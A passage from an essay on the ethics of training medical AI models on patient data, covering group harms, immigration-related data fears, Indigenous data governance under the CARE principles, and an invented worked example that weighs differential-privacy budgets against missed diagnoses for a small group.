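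This evidence makes it likely that fear of enforcement kept some people away from care and insurance. Sharing the data probably added to that fear, though none of the evidence isolates the effect of the sharing.

Patients who stay away from care are missing from the records used to train models, and those who still come may be unusually ill. In Massachusetts, the most urgent visits by patients who were probably undocumented rose from 104 to 122 while their other visits fell, though chance could explain the rise. A model trained on such records could learn the wrong patterns of illness for this group.

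A hospital would also struggle to notice the problem, because most medical records don't contain immigration status. Language is a poor substitute, since visits by Spanish speakers to the same hospitals fell by less than 2%. Al-Rousan and colleagues would like better data on migration, and note that Denmark, Sweden and Canada already link migration histories to health records. But they think American federal surveys and administrative systems should not collect more until Congress bans the use of health data for immigration enforcement. In their view, de-identification and access controls can't replace such a law.

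An American hospital that follows this advice gives up a fairness check to avoid creating a list that someone could later demand. That is probably the right choice for now, because deportation can take a patient from her home and family, and the hospital can't get a list back once it has left the hospital. Without the check, though, nobody will know how badly the model serves these patients.

### Harm to a group when no one is identified

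The Havasupai case involved harm to a whole group. A claim about inbreeding or schizophrenia in a small tribe affects every member, including those who never gave blood, even if no one can tell whose sample was whose.

Technical privacy protections don't always prevent a published finding from harming a whole group. Suppose a hospital reports that 12% of a community of 2,000 people have HIV, compared with 1% elsewhere. Employers and landlords may then treat every member of the community as a risk. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would add a typical error of only about 0.07 percentage points, so the published figure would still be close to 12%. Differential privacy isn't designed to hide facts about groups. Adding enough noise to hide the high rate would also hide it from the clinic that needs the figure to request more money for treatment.

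The only effective safeguards are decisions about which questions researchers may ask and how they publish the answers. People in the community are often best placed to see the danger. Evertsz and colleagues found support for letting communities help decide which data are sensitive and which later uses could cause stigma.

Individual consent is a poor test of whether a group is comfortable with a project. Fernando and colleagues describe research on a planned blood bank in Liberia, where many people feared that researchers would secretly test samples for stigmatising diseases such as HIV. Some might still agree to give blood because they were afraid of losing access to free care if they refused. A hospital that looked only at a high consent rate would miss both fears.

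### Collective control of data

If a project can harm people who never took part, there is a case for giving their group a say as well as the individual participants. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published the best-known statement of this idea, the CARE principles, in 2019.

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
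- Authority to control: they have a right to govern data about their people, lands and resources.
- Responsibility: those who use the data must show how they support Indigenous peoples' self-determination and benefit.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, and they should take part in judging benefits and harms.

The CARE principles complement the earlier FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles are meant to make data easy to reuse, but they don't address who should benefit. Under CARE, a hospital that wanted to train a model on the records of a tribe's members would need the tribe's agreement as well as any consent the law requires from each patient. The Havasupai could then have allowed the diabetes research and refused the study of their ancestors' migration.

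Collective control works best when a group has a recognised government. A tribe usually has one, but Black patients, undocumented immigrants and people with a rare disease do not. Indigenous patients in a city hospital may come from dozens of nations, so no single tribal government could represent them all.

A group's leaders can also disagree with its members. A sensible rule would let the leaders refuse a project on the group's behalf but not volunteer any member's record. This protects members who object when the leaders agree. It also overrides members who want to contribute when the leaders refuse, which is defensible only if the project could affect other members. For example, a tribal council would have a strong claim to stop a study of inbreeding in the tribe, but a weak claim to keep a member's X-ray out of a national pneumonia model that produces no findings about the tribe.

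### Three rules applied to one choice

A measure that protects a small group's privacy sometimes also makes the model worse for that group. In an invented example, a hospital has records from 98,000 patients in a large group and 2,000 in a small one, and it can train its model with a loose privacy budget or a strict one.

| | Loose budget | Strict budget |
|---|---|---|
| Large group: highly exposed contributors | 98 | 0 |
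| Small group: highly exposed contributors | 40 | 0 |
| Large group: ill patients missed each year | 1,568 of 9,800 (16%) | 1,568 of 9,800 (16%) |
| Small group: ill patients missed each year | 40 of 200 (20%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |

One rule is to choose the option that does the least total harm. The strict budget spares 138 people from high exposure but leads to 12 more missed diagnoses a year, or 60 if the hospital uses the model for five years. Over those five years, it does less total harm only if exposing one person is worse, on average, than 0.43 of a missed diagnosis (60 divided by 138). Most exposed patients will probably never be harmed. If one in 100 is, that harm would have to be about 43 times as bad as a missed diagnosis to justify the strict budget.

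Overall totals don't show which group bears the harm. Of the 138 people who gain privacy, 98 are in the large group, while all 60 extra missed diagnoses are in the small group.

Another rule is to give each person equal protection, whatever the total. If this means that nobody may be highly exposed, the hospital must choose the strict budget. But patients can also claim equal protection from missed disease, and the strict budget widens the gap in missed disease from four percentage points to ten. A board applying the rule would therefore reach opposite answers depending on which harm it considered. It could also satisfy the rule by making the model worse for the large group, which would help nobody.

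The third rule gives priority to the worst off. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a version in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A stricter version considers only the worst-off group. The small group is worse off here on both counts, so the board would compare only that group's 40 exposed contributors with its 60 extra missed diagnoses. The strict budget is then justified only if one exposure does more harm than 1.5 missed diagnoses.

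Putting the small group first weakens the case for stronger privacy, because the large group's gain in privacy no longer counts. A board that tightens ε on behalf of a vulnerable group should check that the group would choose stronger privacy.

The likelihood of misuse affects the answer more than the choice between the first and third rules does.

| Exposed patients who come to harm | Least total harm: how bad the harm must be | Small group only: how bad the harm must be |
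|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 43 missed diagnoses | 150 missed diagnoses |
| 1 in 10 | 4.3 missed diagnoses | 15 missed diagnoses |
| 1 in 2 | 0.9 missed diagnoses | 3 missed diagnoses |

A board should therefore ask who might want to use the information against these patients, and whether a smaller ε would stop them. It might stop an employer who can query a published model, but not an agency that can obtain the hospital's original records. For undocumented patients, a strict privacy budget could lead to missed diagnoses without reducing the greatest danger. Removing addresses from the training data and not recording immigration status would help more, and would probably reduce the model's accuracy only slightly.

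### Who should decide

In this example, the small group suffers all the additional missed diagnoses and also has the highest proportion of exposed members. That is a strong reason to let its members make the choice, since they know better than a hospital board how disclosure would affect them. They can't easily choose individually, because the hospital will release a single model with a single privacy budget.

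A hospital could instead convene a panel from the group and show it a table like the one above and an honest account of who might misuse the data. The panel should include people whose records are in the dataset and people likely to need the diagnosis, because these are often different people. The model's developers should not choose the panel's members.

Representation is hard to get right. For the Liberian blood bank, the hospital trained ten traditional leaders in research ethics and invited them to form an advisory board. They could speak about local customs and fears, but the wider project studied malaria in pregnant women, whose concerns the leaders may not have shared. A majority on any panel might also accept a risk that falls mostly on a few members of the group, such as those with HIV. The ethics board should therefore set a minimum level of protection and let the panel choose among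 the options that meet it. The panel also needs the power to refuse a project, because a hospital can ignore advice.

### What would be a fair return

In Geneviève, Martani and colleagues' *Individual notions of fair data sharing from the perspectives of Swiss stakeholders* (2021), experts who were asked about sharing their datasets justified getting something in return by citing their effort, their spending and the importance of their contribution. These are reasonable claims for a registry or a research team, but they suit patients less well. A patient does little work and one record rarely matters much, so her claim to a return rests mainly on the risk she takes.

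Better care is the most fitting return for that risk. A hospital can't guarantee in advance that a model will work for a small group, but it can commit to measuring how much disease the model misses in that group, publishing the result if the group is large enough, and no longer using the model for those patients if it does worse than their doctors. Free access to an X-ray model doesn't help patients whose local clinic has no X-ray machine, so a project that uses a poor region's data may need to pay for equipment or staff as well.

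Uses that came after the original agreement harmed both the Havasupai and the Medicaid patients. A group with a share in governance can also stop new uses before they begin, as long as it has a continuing vote on them under a contract or law that the institution can't set aside.

A return of this kind can make a small risk fair if the group has accepted it, but not a grave one, because a more accurate X-ray model doesn't compensate someone for being deported. In such cases the institution should remove the danger before asking for more records. Al-Rousan and colleagues warn that even a law might not be enough to bring immigrants back into the data, since they would probably need sustained evidence that nobody was using the data for enforcement.
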